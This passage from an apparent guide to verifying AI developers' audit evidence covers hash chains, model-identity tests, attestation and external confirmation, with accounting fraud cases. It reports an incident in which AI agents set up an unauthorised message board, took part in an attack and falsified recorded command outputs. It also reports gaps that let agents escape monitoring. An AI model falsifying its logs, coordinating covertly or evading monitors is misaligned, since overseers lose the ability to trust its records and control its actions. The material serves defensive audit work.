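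In the EU, a developer could send the file through a qualified registered delivery service, which creates a legal presumption that the file arrived intact and that the recorded sender, recipient and times are correct. A qualified archiving service could keep the master copy and issue a signed report that the copy has not changed since the service received it. Both would help if the auditor and the developer later disagreed about which file the developer had handed over.

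#### What the audit file should contain

ISA 230, the auditing standard on documentation, sensibly requires the auditor's records to be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the team did, what it found and how it reached its important conclusions. Spoken explanations alone are not enough. The team must also record the identifying characteristics of the items it tested, who did the work and when, and who reviewed it.

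An entry for the evaluation log that read "log reviewed, no exceptions" would fail this test. A useful entry would give the file's name and hash, the period it covers, the search that produced it, the people on the call, and why the auditor trusted the system it came from. A later reviewer could then confirm that a file is the one the team examined and repeat the work.

Under ISA 230, the audit team should ordinarily finish assembling its file within 60 days of the audit report. After that, nobody may delete anything from the file until the retention period ends. That period is ordinarily at least five years from the report. Anyone who adds something must record the reason, the date and their name. These rules also protect the developer, because auditors who have missed a warning sign have a motive to alter their file.

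A developer may refuse to let a file leave its premises, as the Illinois audit law allows. The auditor can then read the file there and take away only its 64-character hash, from which nobody can reconstruct a long document. If a dispute arises two years later, the developer can show the file to a court or a second auditor, who can use the hash to check that it is the same one. The contract should require the developer to keep the file, since the hash is of little use without it. It should also allow the auditor to take enough notes to explain the conclusion, because a reviewer cannot learn the file's contents from its hash.

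### Tying a redacted copy to the original

Developers often black out trade secrets or names before handing over a document. The redacted copy has a completely different hash from the original, so the original's digital signature is not valid for it. The auditor needs another way to confirm that the redactions are the only changes.

The simplest way to check a redacted document against the original is to have a person compare them. The developer records the hash of the full document before redacting it. An outside lawyer, or an auditor on a supervised visit, then reads both versions side by side and signs a statement listing both hashes and a reason for each redaction. This works with any document but depends on the care and independence of one reader.

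Hashing each part of the document separately removes the need to trust a reader. The developer divides the document into parts *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub>, such as paragraphs, and chooses a long random number *r*<sub>*i*</sub> for each. It then computes

*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*r*<sub>*i*</sub>, *p*<sub>*i*</sub>) for every part, and *R* = *H*(*h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>, …, *h*<sub>*n*</sub>)

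and gives the auditor *R* at the start. To redact the third paragraph, the developer hands over *h*<sub>3</sub> in place of *p*<sub>3</sub> and *r*<sub>3</sub>, and supplies the text and random number for all the others. The auditor recomputes the other hashes, combines them with *h*<sub>3</sub>, and checks that the result is *R*. If anyone has changed a word in a visible paragraph, or dropped a paragraph entirely, the values will differ. If the committee's chair signed *R* in March, or the company had it time-stamped, that evidence also remains valid for the redacted copy.

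The random numbers are necessary because short passages are easy to guess. If a redacted passage contains only a score between 0 and 100 with one decimal place, there are 1,001 possibilities. Without the random number, the auditor could hash all of them in an instant and see which one matches.

Neither method shows that a redaction was justified. The third paragraph might contain a trade secret or a committee member's objection to the launch. If a finding depends on that paragraph, the auditor or someone both sides trust has to read it, and can later use *h*<sub>3</sub> to confirm that the text they read was the redacted paragraph.

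### Before the first hash

The chain of custody for the evaluation log begins on 8 December, but the tests ran in March. If an engineer deleted the failed runs in April, both sides will have recorded the hash of an altered log, and every later check will succeed. The period before the first hash is the weakest point in most handovers. A longer custody record can make this gap harder to notice, because a page of matching hashes makes nine unprotected months look minor. The auditor's file should state the date of the first hash next to the date of the events.

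For past records, the auditor has to cover the nine-month gap with other evidence, such as the access controls on the testing system or a backup from March held by someone else. For future records, the developer can shorten the gap to a few seconds. The testing system could hash each result as soon as a run ends, then either request a time stamp from an outside authority or add the hash to a chain that makes later deletions visible. An engineer who controls the testing software could still change a score before the system computes the hash.

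## Checking logs, test results and the identity of the model

An auditor can read the two-page memo in the invented case in a few minutes, but the evaluation log from the same launch may have millions of lines. A program generated the log and could generate a fake one overnight, without the odd fonts and wrong job titles that can expose a forged memo. The log also identifies the model only by a name an engineer typed into a settings file, so even an unaltered log of real tests may describe a model the company never released.

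The tools for these problems are at different stages. Tamper-evident logs are established technology, and anyone with access to a model can rerun a test on it. Researchers already use statistical tests to identify which model an online service is running. Some processors can sign a statement about the software they run, but using them to audit the largest models is still a proposal. Proofs of training are also at the proposal stage.

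### Logs that reveal later changes

A hash chain links the entries of a log so that a change to one entry affects every value after it. The inputs are the entries *m*<sub>1</sub>, *m*<sub>2</sub> and so on, in order, and an agreed starting value *h*<sub>0</sub>. For each new entry, the software computes

*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub> || *m*<sub>*i*</sub>)

where *H* is a hash function and || means that the software joins the two pieces of data end to end. The output is the latest value, which depends on every entry so far and on their order.

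A toy function shows the effect. It multiplies the previous value by 17, adds the new entry and keeps the last three digits. Suppose the starting value is 5 and the log contains three test scores, 62, 91 and 58:

- *h*<sub>1</sub>: 17 × 5 + 62 = 147
- *h*<sub>2</sub>: 17 × 147 + 91 = 2,590, which gives 590
- *h*<sub>3</sub>: 17 × 590 + 58 = 10,088, which gives 088

If an engineer later changes the 91 to 51, *h*<sub>2</sub> becomes 550 and *h*<sub>3</sub> becomes 408. If he deletes the second score, the chain ends in 557. He could cheat this toy function by choosing a suitable third score, but nobody knows a practical way to do the same with SHA-256.

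An engineer who controls the software can still rewrite the log by changing the second score and recomputing the later values in the chain. The new chain ends in 408 instead of 088 and passes every internal check, so only someone who already holds 088 can tell that the log has changed. The latest value therefore has to reach the auditor, or another outsider, before anyone has a reason to alter the log.

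A developer could send the value every night, so that an engineer could secretly rewrite at most one day's entries. In the invented case, if the developer had sent a value on the evening of 9 March, the day of the approval, no one could have secretly changed the test results after that.

False entries pass all these checks. If the testing program writes 51 when the model scored 91, the chain protects the wrong score just as it would the right one. A test that an engineer runs outside the logging system leaves no entry. A company could also keep two chains and show one to the auditor and the other to a regulator, and the two would notice only if they compared the latest values of their chains.

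#### Proving one entry among a million

To check an early entry in a hash chain, an auditor needs every later entry too, and the developer may not want to hand those over. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For a log of four entries, the software does the following:

1. It hashes each entry, which gives *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, *a*<sub>3</sub> and *a*<sub>4</sub>.
2. It combines neighbours: *b*<sub>1</sub> = *H*(*a*<sub>1</sub> || *a*<sub>2</sub>) and *b*<sub>2</sub> = *H*(*a*<sub>3</sub> || *a*<sub>4</sub>).
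3. It computes the root, *R* = *H*(*b*<sub>1</sub> || *b*<sub>2</sub>), and sends it to the auditor.

To prove later that the third entry was in the log, the developer supplies the entry along with *a*<sub>4</sub> and *b*<sub>1</sub>. The auditor hashes the entry to get *a*<sub>3</sub>, combines *a*<sub>3</sub> with *a*<sub>4</sub> to get *b*<sub>2</sub>, combines *b*<sub>1</sub> with *b*<sub>2</sub>, and checks that the result is *R*.

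Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that an entry is in a log of a million. With SHA-256, they take up 640 bytes. The other entries stay confidential, but if entries are short enough to guess, the software should add a random number to each before hashing it, as with redacted paragraphs.

A Merkle proof shows that an entry is in the log, but it doesn't rule out failed runs elsewhere in the log. The auditor should therefore choose entries by position, for instance by asking for runs 411 to 415, instead of accepting proofs for entries the developer picked.

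Many developers already have something similar for their test code. Git, the usual system for tracking changes to software, identifies each saved version by a hash of its content (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*). Git also has readable labels, but people can move some of these to a different version or delete them, so an auditor recording which code produced a score should write down the hash.

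### Running the tests again

An auditor can check whether the scores in a log are plausible by rerunning a sample of the tests. This requires the saved model, the tasks, the prompts, the settings and the scoring program. The auditor should choose the sample only after the developer has handed over the log or its hash, so that nobody can correct the sampled entries in advance.

If the log includes the model's answers, the auditor can begin by scoring them again. A scoring program that compares each answer with a fixed key should give exactly the scores in the log. Rescoring detects changed scores, but not invented answers.

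To test the answers themselves, the auditor has to let the model attempt the tasks again, and chance then plays a part. A language model usually picks each word at random from a range of likely ones, so an honest rerun may give a different score. Suppose the log shows that the model solved 120 of 400 tasks, or 30%, and the auditor reruns a random 100. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is

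√(0.3 × 0.7 × (1/400 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.051

About 95% of honest reruns should fall within two standard errors, so between 20 and 40 successes would give no reason for doubt. Even if the auditor reran all 400 tasks, chance alone could produce a difference of about 6 percentage points. A rerun can therefore reveal a grossly false score, but not whether someone lowered a score from 30% to 27% to stay below a safety threshold.

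Comparing the runs task by task is more informative, because some tasks are much harder than others. If the log records ten successes in ten attempts at one task and the auditor's ten attempts all fail, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The size of the sample also affects how likely it is to contain a false entry. If someone invented 5% of the entries in a long log, a random sample of 59 would have a 1 − 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or about 95%, chance of including at least one of them. But if someone altered a single entry among 1,000, the same sample would have only about a 6% chance of including it. The auditor should therefore rerun the tests on which the launch decision depended, in addition to a random sample.

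A large difference between a logged result and a later test does not prove that the log is false. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a later tester often cannot tell whether the original result was wrong, the method differed or the company changed the system in the meantime. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested it shortly before could not know whether their findings still applied.

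A successful rerun can also mislead auditors, because it repeats any defect in the original test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that an estimated 30–40% of the target programs in the benchmark behind the Hugging Face incident were impossible to attack in the intended way. Sometimes auditors cannot rerun a test at all. METR could not query the main model involved in the incident, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it afterward. A developer can have good safety reasons for withdrawing a model, but an audit contract should specify how auditors can still test it, perhaps on an isolated computer.

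### Checking that the deployed model is the one tested

Even if the log is intact and the rerun succeeds, the auditor has to find out whether the tested model is the one that customers have used since 12 March.

#### Hashing the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored in files. The developer can hash the weight files of the tested model, and later hash the files on the servers that handle customer requests. If the two hashes match, the files are identical.

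Matching hashes are not conclusive, because in a remote audit an employee of the developer usually computes both, and a hash of a file on a disk does not prove that the server is using that file. A mismatch can also be a false alarm, since a company may convert the weights to a more compact number format before launch, which changes the hash completely but may barely affect the model's behaviour.

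Identical weights don't guarantee identical behaviour either. Ristea and Mavroudis count many other parts of the system as relevant to a safety claim, including the model's standing instructions, the filters that block misuse, the search tools and the serving software. The auditor should ask for one signed list with a hash or version number for each component. If someone switches off a misuse filter after the audit, the system will no longer match the list, even though the weights are unchanged.

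#### Relying on the provider's label

Companies often give a model a dated name to indicate a fixed version. OpenAI's interface also returned a code with each answer, called a system fingerprint, which was meant to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026 by sending the same prompt under six model names, with the same settings and from the same account.

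None of the model names had a stable code. A dated version of GPT-4o returned the fewest different codes, 37, and GPT-4.1 returned the most, 223. No single code accounted for more than 18.8% of any name's answers.

This means the code cannot prove that a deployed system is the audited one, but it does not show that OpenAI kept changing the models. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code means, and some of the variation may come from differences in hardware or serving software that have little effect on the answers. OpenAI has since marked the field containing the code as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

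#### Recognising a model by its answers

An auditor can run statistical tests with less help from the company. The auditor collects answers from the deployed service, compares them with answers from the claimed model, and calculates whether chance could explain the difference. Most research on such tests concerns services that sell access to one model and secretly run a cheaper one.

Simple methods fail to distinguish closely related models. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish four models from quantized copies, which store the weights with less precision to save money. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, although earlier work with the same method had reached about 98% for unrelated models. Asking the models what they were did not help either. They could usually name their family,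 but fewer than 5% of their answers about technical details such as size were correct, and they often gave a false identity when instructed to.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a more sensitive test for services that swap models on only some requests. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or part of a word. The surprisal *s*<sub>*t*</sub> of the token at position *t* is the negative logarithm of its probability, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. If *H*<sub>*t*</sub> is the surprisal that one would expect on average at that position and *σ*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>2</sup> is its variance, the score for the whole answer is

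*z* = Σ(*s*<sub>*t*</sub> − *H*<sub>*t*</sub>) / √(Σ*σ*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>2</sup>)

For an answer of 25 tokens with a variance of 1 each, a total excess surprisal of 15 gives *z* = 15/5 = 3. The test then works like this:

1. The auditor sends, say, 200 prompts to the service and calculates *z* for every answer using the claimed model's weights.
2. The software adjusts one setting, the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, until the scores balance out around zero. This removes differences that affect all the answers, such as an honest company's choice of a higher temperature.
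3. It counts the answers that still score above 3.
4. It raises an alarm if the count exceeds a limit set in advance from honest runs of the claimed model under 16 to 19 different configurations.

The researchers tried this test on 26 services that they considered honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each. They then simulated services that used another model for 10% of requests. With 200 requests, the test caught at least 69% of these services in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. One audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes of computing.

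The exceptions matter more for an audit of a developer. In one combination, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and the test detected none of the substitutions at a rate of 10% and only 7% of those at a rate of 25%. A developer that tested one version and released another would usually be substituting a similarly close version. But it would probably do so for every request, which is easier to detect than occasional substitution.

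The test in *API-TAIL* also needs the claimed model's weights, which the developers of the most capable models rarely give to outsiders. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many verification methods assume access that online services do not offer. An auditor could instead ask the developer to run the scoring program next to the weights, but would then have to trust that the developer loaded the right ones.

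*KBF* (2026) describes a way to check a model's identity without access to its weights. The auditor asks the service for numerical facts at the limit of the claimed model's knowledge and compares the answers with a reference set collected earlier. The method detected all 155 substitutions in its main trial with no false alarms. In a further trial on 28 services sold by unofficial resellers, 7 gave answers inconsistent with the advertised model.

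Other studies confirm that false labels are common in this market. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites a survey in which about 45.8% of the resellers' services failed an identity check, including one sold as GPT-5 that looked like the much smaller GLM-4-9B. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that two kinds of identity test gave broadly consistent results on several resellers. These figures are about resellers and provide little evidence of how often developers mislabel their own models.

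A cheating developer is also harder to catch than a cheating reseller, because it can retrain its model. Cai and colleagues warn that a provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a developer that tunes a new version to give the old version's answers to the questions it expects from an auditor, and they judge that no question-based test can defeat this. The auditor can make such deception harder by keeping the questions secret and sending them from ordinary customer accounts in different places, mixed with normal use.

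For the launch on 12 March, the auditor could collect reference answers while watching the tested model run, then put the same questions to the public service. If the answers clearly differed, the auditor would have good reason to ask the developer what changed. Matching answers would make an accidental mix-up or a crude swap unlikely, but they would not rule out a small update, because tests that distinguish between models are designed to ignore minor variations within the same model.

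### Statements signed by the hardware

Hardware attestation would replace this statistical evidence with a signature. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. Ristea and Mavroudis outline how it could identify a deployed model:

1. The developer loads the model's weights, settings and serving software into the protected area.
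2. The processor hashes what it has loaded.
3. It signs a report that links this hash to a new key, which exists only inside the protected area.
4. The system uses that key to sign every answer it sends.
5. The auditor checks both signatures and compares the hash with the one recorded during the audit.

The auditor receives an answer with proof of the configuration that produced it, but never sees the weights. Developers could run the tests the same way. If the protected area also contained the questions and the scoring program, it could sign the final score, and the auditor would not have to trust the developer's engineers to run the test honestly.

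An auditor would have to find out which components the hash covers, because a misuse filter on another server could change without changing the hash. The developer would also need to report each legitimate update. If a company runs as many configurations as OpenAI's codes suggest, the auditor may have hundreds of approved hashes and would need to know how the configurations behind them differ.

The method also depends on who sets up and controls the equipment. Ristea and Mavroudis say it does not protect against a company that controls the entire attestation system. Researchers have extracted secrets from several kinds of protected processor, sometimes by attaching devices to the memory. A developer that owns the data centre has the physical access to do this, so the auditor might also need cameras, seals or an independent data centre.

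Attestation remains a proposal for the largest models mainly because of the computation, hardware and engineering it requires. Cai and colleagues say that protected processors slow a model down less than purely mathematical proofs do, but require particular hardware. Ristea and Mavroudis add that commercial use would take a lot of engineering and a key-management system that does not yet exist for AI. The alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a model with a given hash produced an answer but reveals nothing else about the model. It requires no trust in a chip maker, but it takes substantial extra computation for large language models.

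### Proving how a model was trained

A matching hash identifies a model but doesn't show how the developer trained it. An auditor may want to know, for example, whether the developer removed instructions for making weapons from the training data, as it claims in its safety report. To produce a proof of training, the developer would hash the data and the training code before training, then save a checkpoint of the unfinished model at regular intervals. It would send the hash of each checkpoint to an outsider straight away.

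The auditor could then pick a few intervals at random. For each one, the auditor would repeat the training from the checkpoint at its start, using the recorded data, and check whether the result was close to the checkpoint at its end. If every result was close, that would be evidence that the stated data and code produced the model.

Sampling reduces the computation needed for the check but can miss violations. If a training run has 1,000 intervals and the auditor repeats 10, the check takes about 1% of the original computation. The auditor would have only about a 40% chance of catching a developer that used forbidden data in 50 intervals. Repeating even 1% of the largest training runs is expensive, and the auditor would need similar hardware and access to confidential data.

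Repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same results, because large computers add numbers in varying orders. The auditor has to accept small differences, and a dishonest developer could try to hide a change within that margin. The proof would also cover only the run that the developer disclosed. The auditor would have to account for how the developer used its computing power to look for a second, secret run.

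### The records in METR's investigation

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows what auditors can do without attested hardware or tamper-evident logs held by an outsider. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August 2026, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data and work with what the company provided.

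They received two main sets of records. One was a copy of the message board the agents had set up without permission. It had about 1.2 million entries, which formed more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions.

At first OpenAI chose which transcripts to supply. It provided about 80 and then another 200, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR tested whether this selection was complete by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and METR could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the selection covered about 30% of agent activity.

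METR described this gap in its draft report, and OpenAI invited the team back to work with a larger set of transcripts. The new set included every transcript from the relevant week and test that contained the message board's address. Selecting by a rule like this is much better than selecting what the company considers relevant, because an auditor can understand the rule and see what it would miss.

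METR then drew another 100 messages. It found the exact action that wrote 93 of them and a likely or certain author for six more, but could not trace the last one. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because one failure in 100 is statistically compatible with nearly 5% of the activity coming from agents missing from the transcripts. Parts of many transcripts were also missing, and METR estimated that the transcripts it had contained a little over 90% of the activity.

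The same method would work in other audits. An auditor can draw random entries from one set of records and look for their counterparts in another. For example, the auditor could draw jobs from the computing records and look for them in the evaluation log. This check will not reveal anything missing from both. METR knew that some agents had also communicated elsewhere, and it relied partly on OpenAI's estimate that this was a small share.

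METR checked the integrity of the records in several other ways.

| Possible problem | What METR did | What it found | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transcripts gave no times for individual actions | Estimated them from moments when an agent had seen a clock, then hid known times to test the method | A median error of about 12 seconds in some 139,000 tests | Some estimates could be wrong by hours where clock readings were rare |
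| Agents falsified the recorded results of their own commands | Searched all the transcripts with an AI model | At least 96 transcripts with falsified results, all of them small and obvious tests | Whether more skilful falsification had escaped notice |
| Agents deleted or edited messages on the board | Searched the transcripts for attempts | Attempts, but no successes | Whether agents changed the board on 19 July, when they had administrator rights, before OpenAI copied it on 20 July |
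| OpenAI removed parts of the transcripts | Looked for signs of redaction | None, and OpenAI stated that there were none | METR had no direct access to the original data |

The falsified results are the clearest example of authentic logs with false content. In one transcript, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the log shows "SPOOFTEST". A hash chain would have preserved that false output. But if OpenAI had sent the board's latest hash to an outsider every night, METR could have checked whether anyone had later changed the messages from the week of the attack.

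METR also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions and found that its own timing estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. This was a sensible check, although OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the times.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for one chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. METR checked samples of their work but said it had to rely substantially on the agents.

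GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it lied in its analysis. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, also called the AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. Auditors who use AI to read logs should have a second model from another company read a sample, where confidentiality allows, and should plant known falsifications to measure how many each model finds.

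OpenAI set the dates and agreed on the questions with METR in advance, and it could redact non-public information from the published report. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers can't verify this, but they at least know that METR saw the full text and vouches for it.

A second review that summer was less open about redactions. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had a researcher examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The researchers had access to internal code and documentation, but only on OpenAI's devices and premises, according to Soni and Mehraj's Reuters report, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They published a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They also said they had not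 verified OpenAI's claim to have fixed the faults, and that their findings described the system as it was up to 21 July.

METR found a way for OpenAI's agents to keep hundreds of their recent actions from being monitored, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. METR estimated that only 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring. An auditor who worked only from the monitoring system's records could therefore have missed up to a quarter of that traffic, even if every record was authentic and intact.

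## Confirming facts with parties outside the developer

An engineer who can rewrite an evaluation log usually cannot change another company's records, so an auditor can ask that company directly and obtain evidence that the developer never handled. Accountants call this external confirmation. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 505 External Confirmations* (2021), the Australian edition of ISA 505, defines it as a direct written response to the auditor from a third party, in paper, electronic or other form. Auditing standards generally rank outside evidence above a company's own, but in three large frauds people inside the company supplied evidence that appeared to come from outside.

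Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow a separate standard, *AS 2310*, issued by their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It applies to audits of fiscal years that end on or after 15 June 2025 and replaced a standard that the PCAOB describes as more than 30 years old. One reason for the change was that inspectors kept finding mistakes in how auditors used confirmations, according to a notice from the SEC, the US securities regulator. The IAASB is also revising ISA 505. According to its *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), the board plans to review a consultation draft in December 2026 and start the consultation in February 2027.

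### The procedure

Suppose that the test results in the safety committee's memo include those of an outside laboratory, which supposedly delivered its report on 6 March, three days before the committee met. The auditor could confirm this as follows:

1. Choose a fact that the laboratory knows at first hand, such as the date on which it sent the report. The laboratory cannot say whether the committee read it.
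2. Find the right person and address without the developer's help, for example through the laboratory's public switchboard. ISA 505 requires auditors to make sure that requests are properly addressed, which includes testing some or all of the addresses before sending anything.
3. Send the request directly, not through the developer.
4. Receive the reply directly. If the laboratory sends it to the developer by mistake, the auditor asks for it again, and under AS 2310 treats the matter as unanswered if no direct reply arrives.
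5. Check that the reply came from the laboratory, for instance by calling the person who supposedly wrote it.
6. Investigate any difference between the reply and the developer's records, and follow up if there is no reply.

If the auditor asks the laboratory to confirm that it reported on 6 March, a busy employee may agree without checking the date. A blank request, which asks for the date without suggesting one, avoids this but takes more effort to answer, so fewer people reply. For a single important date, the auditor should use a blank request and be prepared to send reminders.

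The weakest form of confirmation is the negative request, which asks the recipient to reply only if something is wrong. Silence counts as agreement, even though the message may have gone to a spam folder. ISA 505 allows auditors to rely on such requests alone only under strict conditions, including a low risk of error and a large number of small, similar items. Under AS 2310 they are never sufficient alone, and Britain's audit regulator has banned them (FRC, 2023).

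If the laboratory replies that it sent its report on 11 March, the committee cannot have read the report on 9 March, though the committee may have seen preliminary results. The auditor should ask the laboratory for its covering e-mails, because the developer's explanation is in doubt.

If nobody replies, the auditor looks for other evidence. If none is good enough, ISA 505 requires the auditor to consider what this means for the audit opinion. The standard also mentions getting more replies than expected as a sign of fraud. If all 40 of a developer's customers answer within a day, for example, the auditor might question whether the customers wrote the answers themselves. An answer given only by telephone doesn't count as a confirmation under either standard, so the auditor should ask for it in writing.

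Management may refuse to let the auditor contact an outside party, often because an ill-timed question could disturb a legal dispute or negotiation with that party. ISA 505 requires the auditor to seek evidence that the reason is genuine, reconsider the risk of fraud, and look for the information elsewhere. If the refusal is unreasonable, the auditor must tell the company's board and determine how it affects the audit opinion.

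### Electronic replies and intermediaries

Most replies to confirmation requests now arrive electronically, and it can be hard to establish who sent an e-mail and whether that person had the authority to answer. AS 2310 lists three signs that someone may have intercepted or altered a reply: it comes from an address other than the one the auditor wrote to, it does not identify the respondent, or it does not include the original request or anything else that links the two. These signs are easy to check for, but an intruder who controls the respondent's mailbox would pass all three checks, so calling the respondent on a number the auditor has found independently is a better test.

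The auditor may also be able to view the outside party's records directly. AS 2310 accepts this for a company's cash, for example when the auditor views the balance on the bank's secure website. The British definition of a confirmation could include access through a web portal, according to UK Finance's *Auditing standards and guidance*. An auditor of an AI developer could use the same method with a read-only login to a cloud operator's billing pages. A screenshot from the developer is not equivalent, because the developer chose it and could have edited it.

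Auditors often use an intermediary, a company that runs a secure service for exchanging requests and replies. Under AS 2310, the auditor must understand the intermediary's safeguards against interception and alteration, determine whether they work, and check whether the audited company could override them through ownership, a contract or another business relationship. If it could, the auditor must not use the service. New rules from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) also cover intermediaries, but they apply only to periods ending on or after 15 December 2028, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA updates audit standards related to external confirmations*.

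The rule on overrides applies to the online portals where software companies publish their security certificates and test reports. The developer pays for the portal and decides what appears there, so a certificate downloaded from it is still evidence from the developer, even though another company's name is in the web address.

### Three frauds in which confirmation failed

#### Parmalat

Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, claimed that its Cayman Islands subsidiary Bonlat held €3.95 billion (about $4.9 billion) at Bank of America in New York at the end of 2002. The account did not exist, and Bonlat's auditors relied on a forged confirmation when they approved its financial statements, according to the SEC's summary of its fraud complaint, *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A*.

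The Grant Thornton auditors had started the right procedure. American Banker's *A Banker's Roadmap to the Parmalat Scandal* reports that they prepared a request to Bank of America about three accounts, but that it was unclear whether they posted it themselves or let the Parmalat subsidiary do so. The bank said it never received the request. Three months later, a letter on the bank's stationery, dated 6 March 2003, confirmed all three accounts. The bank employee whose signature was on the letter said she had not signed it. Just Food's *Italy Parmalat reported to be heading for bankruptcy* cites an Italian newspaper's report that the company had apparently used a scanner to copy the bank's logo.

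The check worked when Grant Thornton sent the same question about Bonlat to the real Bank of America on 17 December 2003. The bank's New York branch answered that day that Bonlat had no account there, according to *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?* The auditors then informed the Italian regulator and prosecutors, as Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole* reports. In the nine months between the two letters, Parmalat had offered American investors another $100 million of notes.

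There was reason to ask earlier, since investors were already questioning in 2001 why a company with so much cash kept borrowing, according to the SEC's *First Amended Complaint*. Parmalat's finance chief later admitted that Bonlat's assets and the statements for its bank account were invented. Outside confirmation also depends on the auditors being honest. Italian police arrested two Grant Thornton auditors on 31 December 2003, though the firm maintained that Parmalat had deceived it.

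#### Peregrine Financial

The auditors of Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker in Iowa, sent their confirmation letters to the wrong address. In 2012 the company claimed to hold more than $220 million of its customers' money at U.S. Bank, but the account contained about $5 million. Its founder, Russell Wasendorf, had been stealing from customers for nearly 20 years.

Wasendorf wrote in a confession that he had rented a post office box and given it out as the bank's address. When a request arrived there, he filled in the balance he needed, forged a bank officer's signature and mailed the form back. The National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body, therefore received replies from the same address it had written to. Comparing the two addresses, one of the checks in AS 2310, would have shown no discrepancy.

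The bank reportedly gave the association the true balance once, in 2011, which was only a few million dollars. A fax that appeared to come from the bank then "corrected" the figure to more than $200 million, and the association accepted it. If the association had called the bank at a number from the bank's own directory, the fraud would probably have ended a year earlier.

In the summer of 2012 the association began to require electronic confirmations through an intermediary that had its own connection with the banks. Wasendorf could not intercept these at his post office box, and he confessed within days of having to authorise the new system. The system helped because the intermediary did not rely on Wasendorf for the banks' contact details; an electronic request to an e-mail address he supplied would have been no more reliable than a letter.

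#### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to have €1.9 billion in accounts that trustees managed on its behalf, first in Singapore and later in the Philippines. Wirecard's managers had chosen the trustees and put the auditors in touch with them, so the trustees' statements about the balance were not independent evidence, even though they came from outside the company.

The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that EY's auditors had for several years relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard without asking the Singapore bank itself. After the money had supposedly moved to Manila, the auditors saw people on video calls who claimed to be staff of two Philippine banks, according to German press reports. The calls were staged, and no deepfake was needed because the auditors had no independent way of knowing what the real employees looked like.

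The fraud collapsed in June 2020, when EY contacted the banks through their head offices. Both banks replied that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents were forged. The auditors had also asked for a trial transfer out of the accounts, and the money never arrived. EY fairly described the affair as an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, but that does not explain why the auditors waited so long to ask the bank that supposedly held the money.

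The trial transfer is useful for other audits because it tests a claim directly instead of relying on documents. An auditor who doubts that a developer controls a particular cloud account can ask the developer to start a small job there at a time the auditor chooses, then ask the cloud operator whether the job appeared.

### Confirming an AI developer's claims

Several of the claims in an AI audit concern dealings with other organisations, which should have their own records.

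| Claim by the developer | Whom to ask | Useful question | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has disclosed all its large training runs | Cloud and data-centre operators | How many chip-hours did you bill in each month? | What the chips were computing, and whether the developer used other operators |
| An outsider tested the released model | The evaluator | Which version did you test, when, and what did you report? | Whether the developer changed the model afterwards |
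| It told customers about an incident in time | A sample of customers | When and how did you first hear of it? | What happened to customers who do not reply |
| It holds a valid security certificate | The body that issued it | Is it in force, and which systems does it cover? | Whether the evidence behind it was genuine |

For compute, the auditor compares two totals. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips for 30 days. The operator bills for 20,000 × 24 × 30 = 14.4 million chip-hours, but the jobs in the developer's own records add up to only 11.9 million. If a chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, the missing 2.5 million chip-hours could have produced

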